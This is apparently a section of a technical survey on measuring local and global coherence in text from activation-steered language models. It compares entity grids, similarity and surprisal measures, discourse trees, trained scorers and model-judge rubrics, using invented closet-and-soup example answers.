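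Looping text scores even better here than in the entity grid, because two identical sentences have a cosine of exactly 1. Suppose the first three sentences of answer B form two pairs with cosines of 0.4 and 0.5, for an average of 0.45. Two more copies of the last sentence add two pairs with a cosine of 1, and the average rises to 0.73. With enough copies it approaches 1, the highest possible score. Steering may also raise the average without any looping. If a cooking vector makes every sentence mention food, neighbouring sentences become more alike, whether or not they follow from each other.

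High similarity is not a sign of good writing in ordinary text either. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) computed 17 features, including this measure and an entity-grid measure, for 1,471 stories by people and by models up to GPT-4. The human stories that literary experts preferred had lower similarity between adjacent sentences. Marco and colleagues suggest that experts may enjoy less predictable transitions between sentences. For steered text, measuring how far similarity has moved from the unsteered baseline, in either direction, therefore makes more sense than treating a higher value as better.

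### Telling original text from shuffled text

Human ratings are expensive, so Barzilay and Lapata introduced a cheaper test in 2005. They shuffled the sentences of a text and checked whether a model scored the original higher than the shuffled version. Guessing would be right half the time. A harder variant removes one sentence, and the model has to find where it came from.

By 2019, the best entity grids passed the shuffling test easily but did poorly when the disruption was small. *A Unified Neural Coherence Model* (Moon, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2019) showed this with *Wall Street Journal* articles. The harder test reordered sentences only within windows of three sentences and left the rest of each article unchanged.

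| Model | Whole article shuffled | Three windows shuffled | One window shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural entity grid | 88.5% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Model by Moon and colleagues | 93.2% | 81.2% | 64.4% |

The neural grid combines evidence from the whole article into one score, which loses the position of each pattern. Moon and colleagues added a component that compares each sentence directly with the next, and trained the model only on the windows that differed. These changes greatly improved accuracy when three windows were out of order, but the model was still wrong about a third of the time when only one was.

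The test with whole articles is now close to solved. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) cites a 2021 model that got 97.88% right. But a high score is little evidence that a model can judge steered text, because shuffling does a different kind of damage. Shuffling only moves sentences that belong in the article, while a steered model may write sentences that don't belong in the answer at all. Shuffling also never creates a loop, so a model trained this way doesn't learn to penalise loops. The test itself partly fails on Answer B, because six of the 120 possible orders of its five sentences give exactly the same text. If a model writes only copies of one sentence, the test can't be used, because every order gives the same text.

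### Whether incoherence surprises a language model

Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, wanted to know which specific faults a language model reacts to. They used pairs of texts that differ in one respect and measured *surprisal*, which is how unexpected each token is given the text before it:

s(tᵢ) = −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₀ … tᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3. Beyer and colleagues averaged surprisal over the relevant part of the text and counted how often the incoherent version had the higher average. They tested two small models, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations.

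| Change to the text | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences of a story shuffled | 86% | 78% |
| First four sentences shuffled, surprisal measured on the last | 50% | 44% |
| Sensible ending replaced with an implausible one | 61% | 57% |
| Pronoun replaced with the full phrase, *Wall Street Journal* | 53% | 44% |
| Pronoun replaced with the full phrase, fiction | 42% | 36% |
| Second statement contradicts the first, same speaker instead of a new one | not tested | 59% |

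The models responded to a fully shuffled story but hardly to subtler changes. When only the first four sentences were out of order, the models gave the last sentence a lower probability no more often than chance. Results for connectives varied widely. GPT-2 almost always detected when another word replaced the preposition "as", a change that mostly spoils the grammar. But when "although" replaced "as" in the sense of "because", the rest of the sentence became less probable in only 44% of cases.

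Some of these scores understate how well the models did. Beyer and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that a story's last sentence sometimes still made sense after the earlier sentences were shuffled. Some statements that were supposed to contradict each other were compatible, such as wanting to be a famous artist and working as a kindergarten teacher. They had no human scores to show what a perfect result would look like.

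The pronoun test is the most relevant to loops. In one example, a speaker mentions "a man at the top of the ladder" and then adds either "you can't see him yet" or the same remark with the full phrase in place of "him". The repetition is clumsy, but neither model gave the pronoun version a clearly lower average surprisal. This is probably because a language model can easily predict words that have just appeared, so a long copied phrase lowers the average. An exact loop would lower it in the same way, on a larger scale.

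Both models are tiny by current standards, and newer ones probably detect more. However, *When Context Misleads* (2026) found a related weakness in Dutch and multilingual language models. They assigned lower surprisal to coherent stories, but distracting material in the story also affected their surprisal. If the same holds for steered text, the word "onion" in an answer about closets may have lower surprisal once the answer has mentioned soup.

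### Recent models and steered text

Entities and discourse relations still help modern classifiers judge coherence. Liu and Strube linked sentences that share a noun or refer to the same thing, and used a parser to label the discourse relations between neighbouring sentences. They trained a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B to sort texts into low, medium and high coherence. On the GPT-3 stories that people rated for Maimon and Tsarfaty, the classifier was right 63.1% of the time with the text alone, 65.8% with the entity links added, 66.7% with the relations added and 69.1% with both.

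Without training, the same Llama model got 50.1% right from the text alone and 53.8% with both kinds of link. More than half of the stories had the top rating, so a program that always answered "high" would have done about as well. This is a reason to be careful with model judges, although an untrained 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge.

The links helped most with bad texts, which are the ones that matter in a study of damage. Liu and Strube also tested the classifier on essays by learners of English. For one essay question, fewer than a tenth of the essays were in the low class, and adding both kinds of link raised the classifier's accuracy on those from 66.7% to 81.2%.

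None of this work used steered text, and apparently no published study has applied centering theory, entity grids, discourse parsers or adjacent-sentence similarity to it. Steering researchers have mostly used other measures. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a judge's assessment of coherence, cross-entropy (the average surprisal of the tokens) and answer length.

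*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It used a model judge to score 15 features of steered and unsteered answers as absent, moderate or strong. One feature, reasoning depth, measures how well a text connects its conclusions to reasons, which overlaps with the causal relations that a discourse parser identifies. Steering generally increased reasoning depth in Qwen3-8B and reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A drop in local coherence therefore may not be a general effect of steering, at least for this kind of link. The study also scored repetition separately, so that repetitive text would not be mistaken for well-connected text. But the judge gave each answer only one score per feature, which doesn't show where a link broke.

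The older measures could show this, because they produce a value for every pair of neighbouring sentences. Anyone who tries them on steered text should first count and remove exact repeats, then compare the remaining text with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. Removing the repeats lowers answer B's continuity score from 0.25 to 0.17. It doesn't help with answer A, where the kitchen comparisons would still look like a loss of coherence.

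## Global coherence: the topic and plan of a whole text

Measures of local coherence compare neighbouring sentences, so they can fail to detect that a text has drifted from closets to soup in small steps. Linguists have explained the coherence of a whole text by its gist, its writer's purposes and the relations between its parts. Researchers have turned some of these ideas into measures, but few have tested them on steered text.

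### The gist of a text

In 1977 the linguist Teun van Dijk used the term *macrostructure* for the overall meaning of a text, which a headline or an abstract usually expresses. In 1978 he and the psychologist Walter Kintsch described how a reader could derive it. The reader drops details that nothing else in the text depends on, replaces several particular things with a general one, and replaces a series of steps with the action they make up. Applying these rules repeatedly eventually reduces the text to a sentence or two.

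A reader applying the rules to answer A deletes the kitchen comparisons, because nothing else in the answer depends on them, and generalises eye level and the top shelf to "places to keep clothes". The gist is then roughly "empty the closet and store your clothes by how often you wear them". Answer D reduces to "sort your clothes" and "make soup". A reader could combine these only by generalising to something like "do some chores", which would cover almost any two instructions. The rules don't limit how general a gist may be, so anyone who uses them as a test has to choose a limit.

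A simple way to apply this to steered text would be to have people summarise each answer in one sentence without seeing the prompt, then check whether the summary fits the prompt. This could show that answer D has no single gist, but not where the answer went wrong.

### Nested purposes

Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed in 1986 that a writer's purposes hold a text together. They divided a text into segments, each with a purpose that contributes to the purpose of a larger segment, up to one purpose for the whole text. In answer A, the overall purpose is to help the user organise the closet. Emptying it, sorting the clothes and putting them back all contribute to that purpose, and the advice about eye level and the top shelf contributes to putting them back. The soup recipe in answer D also has a clear purpose, but that purpose doesn't contribute to organising a closet. An analyst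 can take the overall purpose from the prompt without deciding whether the model has purposes of its own.

On this account, a digression is acceptable when the writer interrupts one purpose to serve another and then resumes the first where they left off. Answer D would be odd but coherent if a sixth sentence returned to the piles on the bed. A reader therefore can't tell digression from drift until the text returns to its earlier purpose or ends.

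Petersen, Lioma and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities*, summarise the theory as three factors: a text's purposes, its division into segments, and the things in focus at each point. They note that most computer models of coherence deal with the third. This is probably because a program can count mentions of a thing much more easily than it can recognise a purpose.

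### A tree of relations

William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out rhetorical structure theory, the basis of the RST Discourse Treebank, in 1988. They called the more central part of a relation the *nucleus* and the part that supports it the *satellite*. A satellite usually makes sense only with its nucleus, which makes sense alone. The textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside." The first sentence is the nucleus and the second is a satellite that gives evidence for it. Other relations, such as a list or a contrast, join equally central parts.

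Here is one possible tree for answer A. Capitals mark relations between equally central parts, and each satellite stands below its nucleus.

```
SEQUENCE
├─ Take everything out of the closet first
│    └─ comparison: the way a cook clears the counter before dinner
├─ Sort the clothes into those you wear every week
│  and those you wear a few times a year
└─ CONTRAST
     ├─ Hang the everyday clothes at eye level
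     │    └─ reason: because they are your salt and olive oil
     └─ The rest can go on the top shelf
          └─ comparison: like the big pot you only need at Christmas
```

Another analyst might label the contrast a list, but the tree would have the same shape. All the kitchen material is in satellites, and deleting them removes 26 of the answer's 66 words and leaves a complete plan for the closet. The tree handles answer A better than the entity grid, which counted the same comparisons as a loss of continuity. This suggests a rough test for steered text: the plan is probably intact if the target concept appears only in satellites, but may have been replaced if the concept takes over the nuclei.

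Answer D produces two trees:

```
Start by sorting your clothes into piles on the bed
└─ elaboration: The biggest pile will probably be sweaters
     └─ elaboration: which you only need in cold weather

          (nothing below helps with the closet)

SEQUENCE
├─ A good soup starts with onions, softened slowly in butter
├─ Once they are soft, add stock and two chopped carrots
│  and simmer for half an hour
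└─ background to both: Cold weather is also when people want soup
```

The third sentence is the first that doesn't attach. Jurafsky and Martin define elaboration as giving more information about the situation in the nucleus, and people's appetite for soup is not information about the sweaters. But the definition is loose enough that a generous analyst could treat the third sentence as an elaboration of "cold weather", place the recipe below it, and get one tree for the whole answer. The first sentence would be the only nucleus at the top level of that tree, and the other 48 of the answer's 58 words would be detail below it. A complete tree is therefore not enough to show that a text has a plan, and it helps to read the main nuclei alone.

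Parsing software makes this problem worse. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common type of parser that cuts the text into clause-like units and processes them from left to right. At each step, it either takes in the next unit or merges the last two pieces, choosing a relation and a nucleus, until everything forms a single tree. Such a parser would attach the soup to the sweaters somehow, because it cannot leave a piece unattached. Researchers would need to check its confidence in each merge.

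### Similarity to the prompt along the text

A much cheaper measure compares every sentence with the prompt. If p is the embedding of the prompt and sᵢ that of the i-th sentence, then

gᵢ = cos(p, sᵢ)

and a plot of gᵢ against i shows how the text moves towards or away from its topic. The plot matters more than the average. Suppose the five sentences of answer D have the values 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and those of answer C, where closet tips alternate with kitchen tips, have 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Both average 0.3, but one text leaves the topic for good and the other keeps coming back.

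Good answers also move away from the wording of the prompt as they get into details. An answer about the closet may mention cedar or moths, although the question doesn't. It would be fairer to compare steered text with the average embedding of many unsteered answers to the same question, or with the unsteered values at the same position in the text. Successful steering also lowers the curve, because a sentence about the big pot at Christmas is less like the question than one about the top shelf alone. A constant gap between the steered and unsteered curves from the first sentence would fit that explanation, while a gap that widens along the text looks more like drift. The measure misses loops, because the similarity stays the same when a model repeats one relevant sentence.

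### Graphs of shared entities

Petersen and colleagues used the entity grid to connect sentences that are far apart. Following earlier work by Guinaudeau and Strube, they drew a graph with one node per sentence and a line between any two sentences that mention the same entity. Applying this to the four closet answers, with the same rules for counting entities as in the grids above and three copies of the looping sentence in answer B, gives:

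| Answer | Neighbouring pairs with a link | Pairs further apart with a link |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Answer D has links between all neighbours and none between more distant pairs, so its graph is a simple chain. A chain is a good reason to look more closely at an answer about organising a closet, although a how-to guide could have the same shape if each step used the product of the last. Answer B again gets the best result, but for a reason other than coherence.

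Petersen and colleagues also tried a measure without a graph. They reasoned that a text drifts when it keeps introducing new things, and calculated the *entropy* of its entities:

H = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

Here p(e) is the share of all mentions that go to entity e. Entropy is low when a text keeps returning to a few things, and lower values are supposed to mean more coherence. Counting every mention gives 2.85 for answer A, 3.37 for answer D and 1.25 for answer B. Answer D scores worse than A, as it should, though part of the difference arises because D has 15 mentions and A has 10. This version ignores order, so a shuffled text gets the same value. Without any training, their measures did about as well as two established models at telling original from reordered text.

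### CoUDA

Other researchers have trained models to score coherence directly. In *CoUDA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, with 233 million parameters, to score global and local coherence separately. Their coherent examples were the first two to five sentences of 20,000 CNN and Wikipedia articles. They shuffled these sentences to make globally incoherent examples.

For local damage, they removed one sentence from the middle and had another model write a replacement. This model saw only the text before the gap or only the text after it, so its sentence tended to fit one side and not the other. In one damaged article, about three cities competing to host the 2018 Winter Olympics, a committee is about to meet to pick the host, but in the next sentence it has only just received the applications. They discarded replacements that another program flagged as too obviously wrong,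 because a classifier learns little from easy examples.

The trained classifier f gives any text a value from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the whole text and to each pair of neighbouring sentences, and combined the results:

- global score = f(whole text)
- local score = average of f(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) over all neighbouring pairs
- overall score = (1 − λ) × global score + λ × local score, with λ = 0.5

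Across 1,600 machine-written news summaries, CoUDA's overall score correlated with human coherence ratings at a Spearman's ρ of 0.656. UniEval, a trained evaluator three times the size, reached 0.587, and a judge based on GPT-3.5 reached 0.435. Averaging the correlations among summaries of the same article gave 0.600 for CoUDA and 0.582 for a GPT-4 judge. These judges date from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how CoUDA compares with current ones.

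The global and local scores overlap. Shuffling a text breaks both its plan and the links between neighbouring sentences, and a bad replacement sentence can do the same. Training on shuffled texts alone gave a ρ of 0.582, training on replaced sentences alone gave 0.629, and training on both gave 0.656. Yet when Zhu and colleagues compared the two scores, the global score agreed better with people than the local one did, apparently because it responds to both kinds of damage.

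Answer D resembles neither kind of damaged text, because its sentences are in a sensible order and each one fits the last. If CoUDA did detect the problem, it might give answer D a local score of 0.9 and a global score of 0.3. The overall score would be 0.6, the same as for a text that scores 0.6 on both, so a study of steering should report the two scores separately.

### Does global coherence require local coherence?

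Answer D shows that a text can have good links between neighbouring parts and still lack a plan, and something similar happens in human speech. In *Going off the rails*, Hoffman, Cogdell-Brooke and Thompson (2020) studied seven people who had trouble selecting relevant knowledge after a stroke in the left half of the brain. They asked each person questions such as how to look after a dog, and used vectors for word meanings to score how well the speech kept to the topic and how well each part followed from the one before. Compared with 12 healthy people of similar age, the patients had severely impaired global coherence but not local coherence.

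Hoffman and colleagues suggest that each idea still led to the next in the usual way, but that the patients could not hold back associations unrelated to the question. Before scoring, the researchers removed false starts and immediate repetitions, which made up 9% of the patients' words and 1.6% of the comparison group's. That was reasonable for studying the message, but it means the good local scores apply to edited speech. The patients also had no time limit, unlike the comparison group, though scoring only their first minute gave very similar results.

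The opposite combination is a sound plan with broken links. This invented answer is an example:

> Take everything out of the closet. Nevertheless, sort the clothes by how often you wear them. It goes at eye level if you wear it every week. For example, the top shelf is for the rest.

The connectives are wrong and "it" has nothing to refer to, but most people could still follow the advice. CoUDA's damaged Olympics article is a milder case. One sentence doesn't fit, but a reader can still tell what the article is about.

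Petersen and colleagues nevertheless repeat a common claim, taken from Barzilay and Lapata, that global coherence requires local coherence. The stroke patients don't contradict this, because they had local coherence without global coherence, and the claim rules out only global coherence without local coherence. Some evidence seems to support the claim. In *Poor coherence in older people's speech*, Hoffman, Loginova and Russell (2018) recorded 60 healthy adults answering 14 questions each. The adults' global and local coherence scores had a correlation of 0.79, so people who kept to the topic usually also connected one remark to the next.

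But when the scores come from embeddings, some of this connection between local and global coherence is due to geometry. Two sentences that are both close to the topic cannot be far from each other. If each has a cosine of g with the topic, and g is positive, their cosine with each other is at least 2g² − 1, which is 0.62 for g = 0.9. A text can still drift far from its start when each sentence is close to the last. If each sentence points 30 degrees away from the one before, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, yet after three such steps in the same direction the cosine with the first sentence is 0. A scorer based on similarity will therefore tend to show local coherence without global coherence more easily than the opposite, whatever the text is like.

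Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as local coherence. If local coherence requires correct pronouns and connectives, the broken closet answer is a counterexample, and so is a terse list of tips about hangers, coats and cedar. The claim is more plausible if local coherence only requires that a reader can see why one sentence follows another. But readers often see this because they have already recognised the plan. The tips about coats and cedar belong together only because both help with a closet. In such cases the local connection depends on the global one, much as Morgan argued about pronouns.

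A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A text can stay coherent overall when a few sentences don't follow from the ones before them, but if almost no sentence makes sense after the one before it, a reader can't work out the text's plan. A poor local score is therefore a reason to check a steered text's global coherence, but it doesn't replace that check.

### Why length matters

A continuation of 100 tokens is about 75 words, or perhaps five sentences. That is long enough to show a garbled word or a short loop, but seldom long enough to show that a text has lost its plan. The loss is visible in Answer D's 58 words only because the answer was written to show it. After three sentences, it could still have been an answer about closets with a brief aside.

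Short texts also give a model few chances to drift. If a steered model has a 2% chance of leaving the topic for good at each sentence, the chance that it has done so by the end of n sentences is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five sentences and 70% for sixty. Most of the short answers that did drift would have only a sentence or two left in which a reader could notice it.

Most of the evidence about a text's plan is in pairs of sentences that are not neighbours, and the number of these distant pairs grows quickly with the length of the text. A text with n sentences has n − 1 neighbouring pairs and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 distant pairs. Five sentences have four neighbouring pairs and six distant ones, while thirty sentences have 29 and 406.

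Length also mattered in the 2018 study of healthy speakers. Everyone had a minute per question, and those who said more had lower global coherence, but their local coherence was no different. A steering vector that makes answers longer might therefore lower the global score just because longer answers have more room to drift off topic, so researchers should compare steered and unsteered text of the same length.

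CoUDA agreed less well with human ratings on summaries of more than five sentences. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because none of its training examples were that long. The GPT-3.5 judge was less accurate overall but about equally accurate at every length.

Many steering evaluations use texts too short to show global failures. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) had 23 people rate 296 steered and unsteered answers, none longer than 128 tokens. They told the raters to ignore whether an answer felt complete. This was fair, since the limit cut some answers off mid-sentence, but the raters therefore did not judge whether the model would have finished what it began.

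### Steering over several turns of conversation

A model has much more opportunity to lose coherence in a conversation, and steering may have an additional effect there. To avoid repeating computation, a language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *cache* and reuses them to generate each new token. If the earlier tokens were steered, the cache contains the steered results. Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Activation Duality*, attribute the loss of coherence over several turns to these stored results.

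Xenos and colleagues measured how steered text changes over 20 turns of conversation. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, in 30 conversations per method. Each reply had a limit of 300 tokens, and the follow-up questions made sense only in the context of earlier turns. A model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

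| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Vector by Xenos and colleagues | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With the difference-of-means vector, the concept appeared as often at the end of a long conversation as at the start, but the model fell into repetition loops. The unsteered model stayed fluent, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the damage. The researchers' own vector, which leaves out directions that the concept shares with other concepts, did far better but still lost some fluency. They chose the settings for each method using only the first turn, so a strength that looks safe in one reply can be too high over twenty replies.

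These results don't show that the cache was responsible, because the model's own damaged replies were also in its context. They also don't measure global coherence. Xenos and colleagues stopped scoring relevance after the first turn because later questions depended on earlier ones, so a fluent reply about islands would count as a success even if it ignored the conversation.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures repetition across turns. It counts sentences whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any sentence from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that have already appeared. Both figures rise in any long conversation, so the paper also reports them for unsteered conversations. With every token of Llama-3.3-70B steered towards compassion, coherence fell over ten turns and repetition rose above the unsteered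 level. Steering towards honesty for five turns also increased repetition, but coherence held up. The difference could be due to the trait or to the number of turns. The judge's coherence score was based on fluency, structure and grammar, so it too may have missed a loss of plan.

Vitenko tested the cache separately by keeping the text fixed. He took 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that a steered reasoning model had already written and ran each through the model twice, once with steering at the original positions and once without. Because the text was identical, any change in the probability of a later token had to come from the steering. For tokens directly after a steered paragraph break, the probability changed by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all the other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of them the ratio of the two probabilities was between 0.8 and 1.2.

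The cache therefore had very little effect here, but Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks, and only about 1% of tokens came right after one. He suggests this may be why the effects did not accumulate. The same test on a model steered at every token, with steering switched off for the final reply, would show how much of the damage comes from the cache and how much from the bad text in the model's context.

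## The single coherence score used in steering studies

Most steering studies ask a model judge to rate each answer's coherence with one number, usually from 0 to 2, 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, rather than measuring the links between sentences or the plan of the text. The researchers then average the scores or discard every answer below a minimum. This works well for finding text that has collapsed, but it is much less informative about milder damage, partly because "coherence" means something different in almost every study.

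### How a model judge produces a score

The judge's prompt contains the answer, a *rubric* that describes what the scores mean, and usually the question. In the simplest version, the judge returns only a number. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) used this version with GPT-4o-mini and a scale from 1 to 5, so its data can't show why an answer got a 2.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the judge's probabilities instead. (A later version of the paper has the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*) GPT-4.1 had to reply with a single token, and they combined the probabilities that it gave to different numbers from 0 to 100. The usual way to do this is a weighted average, where p(k) is the probability of the number k:

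score = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k)

Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, uses more information than taking only the most likely score, but it can hide the judge's uncertainty. A judge that splits its probability equally between 20 and 80 produces a score of 50, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 50.

Bas and Novak treated a score as missing if the judge refused or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. Badly damaged text may be more likely than other text to produce a missing score. If so, leaving these cases out makes steering look less harmful than it was.

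### What the rubrics measure

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, has no coherence score. Its judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The prompt for each score instructs the judge to disregard coherence. One published example is an off-topic answer that correctly gets full marks for fluency under this rubric.

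Other studies have a coherence score but define it differently. Bas and Novak describe it as "internal logical consistency and fluency given the preceding context", and score relevance separately, penalising digressions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the score covers fluency, structure and grammar, but not logic.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) scores coherence by whether an answer makes sense as a response to its question. A score of 0 means incoherent or invalid text, 50 means a partly coherent answer that is confused or rambling, and 100 means the model appears to have understood the question and shows no obvious confusion.

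Sprejer and colleagues use the most detailed rubric, which they adapted from one that Naismith and colleagues published in 2023 for grading written English. Most of its levels are based on whether the overall purpose is clear, whether the ideas progress and connect, whether the structure suits the task, and whether word choice or grammar hinders understanding. Of the rubrics in these studies, it comes closest to measuring global coherence.

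The lowest level, 1, is for test-takers who don't respond in good faith, for example by writing random letters or giving a memorised answer to another question. A fluent essay on the wrong topic and a string of random letters can therefore get the same score. Naismith and colleagues' scores agreed well with human ratings, but Sprejer and colleagues changed the levels and used them on a kind of text that students seldom write.

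| Score | Scale | Wording and grammar | Logic | Organisation | Fit with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench*, fluency | 0–2 | yes | no | no | no |
| *AxBench*, relevance | 0–2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Bas and Novak, coherence | 0–100 | yes | yes | no | partly |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | 0–100 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cao and colleagues | 0–100 | partly | partly | partly | yes |
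| Sprejer and colleagues | 1–5 | yes | partly | yes | yes |

Because of these differences, the same reply can get a high score from one judge and a low score from another. If a model answers the closet question with nothing but a good soup recipe, a judge that considers only fluency, structure and grammar should give the reply close to 100. The rubric by Cao and colleagues calls for a low score, because the recipe doesn't answer the question. Under the rubric by Sprejer and colleagues, the reply would probably get the lowest score, 1. *AxBench* would presumably give it 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency.

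### AxBench's combined score

*AxBench* combines its three scores into one using the harmonic mean. If C is the score for the concept, I for relevance to the instruction and F for fluency, the overall score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. The harmonic mean stops a method from making up for a complete failure in one respect by doing well in the others. An unsteered answer with no trace of the concept might get (C, I, F) = (0, 2, 2). An ordinary average would give it 1.33 out of 2 even though nothing had changed, whereas the harmonic mean gives it 0.

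However, the combined score doesn't show which part went wrong. Answer D, which starts with the closet and ends with a soup recipe, might get (2, 1, 2), because it is full of cooking and fluent but only partly relevant. Now take an invented answer with the opposite problem:

> Take all things out from closet first, like cook is clearing counter. Then sorting clothes by how much you wear. Everyday clothes goes at eye level, they are your salt. Others on top shelf.

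This is badly worded but gives the user the whole plan, so it might get (2, 2, 1). The two calculations are

- answer D: 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 3/2 = 1.5
- badly worded answer: 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 3/2 = 1.5

One text wanders off topic and the other has poor grammar, but both get the same score. Answer C would probably also get (2, 1, 2), although it keeps returning to the closet.

With three possible values for each part, there are 27 combinations but only five possible results:

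| Combined score | Parts | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all three are 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | one is 1, the others are 2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | two are 1, the other is 2 | 3 |
| 1 | all three are 1 | 1 |
| 0 | at least one is 0 | 19 |

A score of 0 can mean that the steering did nothing, that the model ignored the question, or that the text is gibberish. The curve of average score against steering strength may therefore be low when steering is weak, because the concept is missing, and low again when it is strong, because the text has broken down. Publishing the three averages next to the combined one would show which has happened, and it would require no further judging.

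### How far scores fall under steering

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, from putting double spaces between words to impersonating Marie Curie, with 1,000 evaluation prompts for each. They computed their steering vectors with the difference-of-means method used in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on persona vectors. Mean coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 when they described the persona in the prompt instead. Mean relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

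This is a large drop, but it is hard to tell from the average what a typical steered answer was like. An average of 49.3 could come from answers that were all half coherent, or from a mixture in which 56% scored 88, as good as prompted text, and the rest scored 0. The average also depends on steering strength. Bas and Novak tried multipliers from 1 to 20 and found that coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero, while the target trait was most visible at low or moderate strengths. If the overall average includes many high multipliers, it understates the quality achievable at a sensible strength.

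Coherence and relevance fell by similar amounts, which has at least two possible explanations. The same answers may have broken down and lost points on both scales, or some answers may have gone off topic while others became illogical. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, but a table could if it counted the answers that failed on coherence only, on relevance only and on both.

Sprejer and colleagues tested *Auto Steer*, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish examples of the behaviour from other text, then steers with those features. The team paired each of 14 requests with each of 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had two Llama models explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. The judge rated the explanations for the behaviour and for coherence,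 each out of 5.

| Method | 8B: behaviour | 8B: coherence | 8B: correct | 70B: behaviour | 70B: coherence | 70B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting did not reduce coherence, but it raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, and such small effects are less likely to reduce coherence. A stronger effect doesn't always reduce coherence more, though. On the 8B model, combining the prompt request with steering produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone, with slightly better coherence. The study used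 only the tool's default steering strength, so a weaker setting might have done better.

The averages also don't show how much the answers varied. Under Auto Steer, the 8B model's coherence scores ranged over the whole scale, with a median of about 2. The 70B model's median was about 4, and its average of 3.89 included a minority of very poor answers. A user would notice those more than a slight decline in every answer.

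An earlier test of Auto Steer found a much smaller drop in coherence, about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It used 10 behaviours, with 30 mostly open-ended prompts for each, such as requests for a story or personal advice. Both tests used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the earlier rubric was much simpler. It defined coherence as logical consistency and fluency, with 1 for incomprehensible text, 3 for partly coherent text and 5 for fully coherent text.

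In the later test, scores fell by 2.3 points for the 8B model and 1.1 points for the 70B model, compared with the question alone. The results may differ because of the task, the behaviours, the rubric or changes Goodfire made to its software between the tests. A point on one scale isn't the same as a point on the other, so these numbers don't show that the tool got worse.

### Using a minimum score to choose settings

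Researchers also use coherence scores to decide how strongly to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes experiments on models whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told them to be dishonest or dismissive. The team looked for the layer and strength that best restored honesty or compassion among settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the same model had with a good system prompt and no steering.

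A rule like this excludes settings that ruin most of the text, but it applies only to the average score. If the unsteered average is 95, the minimum is 85.5. A setting could reach that minimum if every answer scored 85.5, or if nine answers in ten scored 95 and the tenth was gibberish that scored 0. Adding a limit on the share of very low scores would rule out the second case.

The chosen settings had coherence scores of roughly 87 to 95, so steering can work while the text stays fluent. But these scores are high partly because of the selection rule, and they don't show how steering affects coherence in general. At some later layers, coherence dropped severely when the team used a high multiplier.

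### Using a minimum score to discard answers

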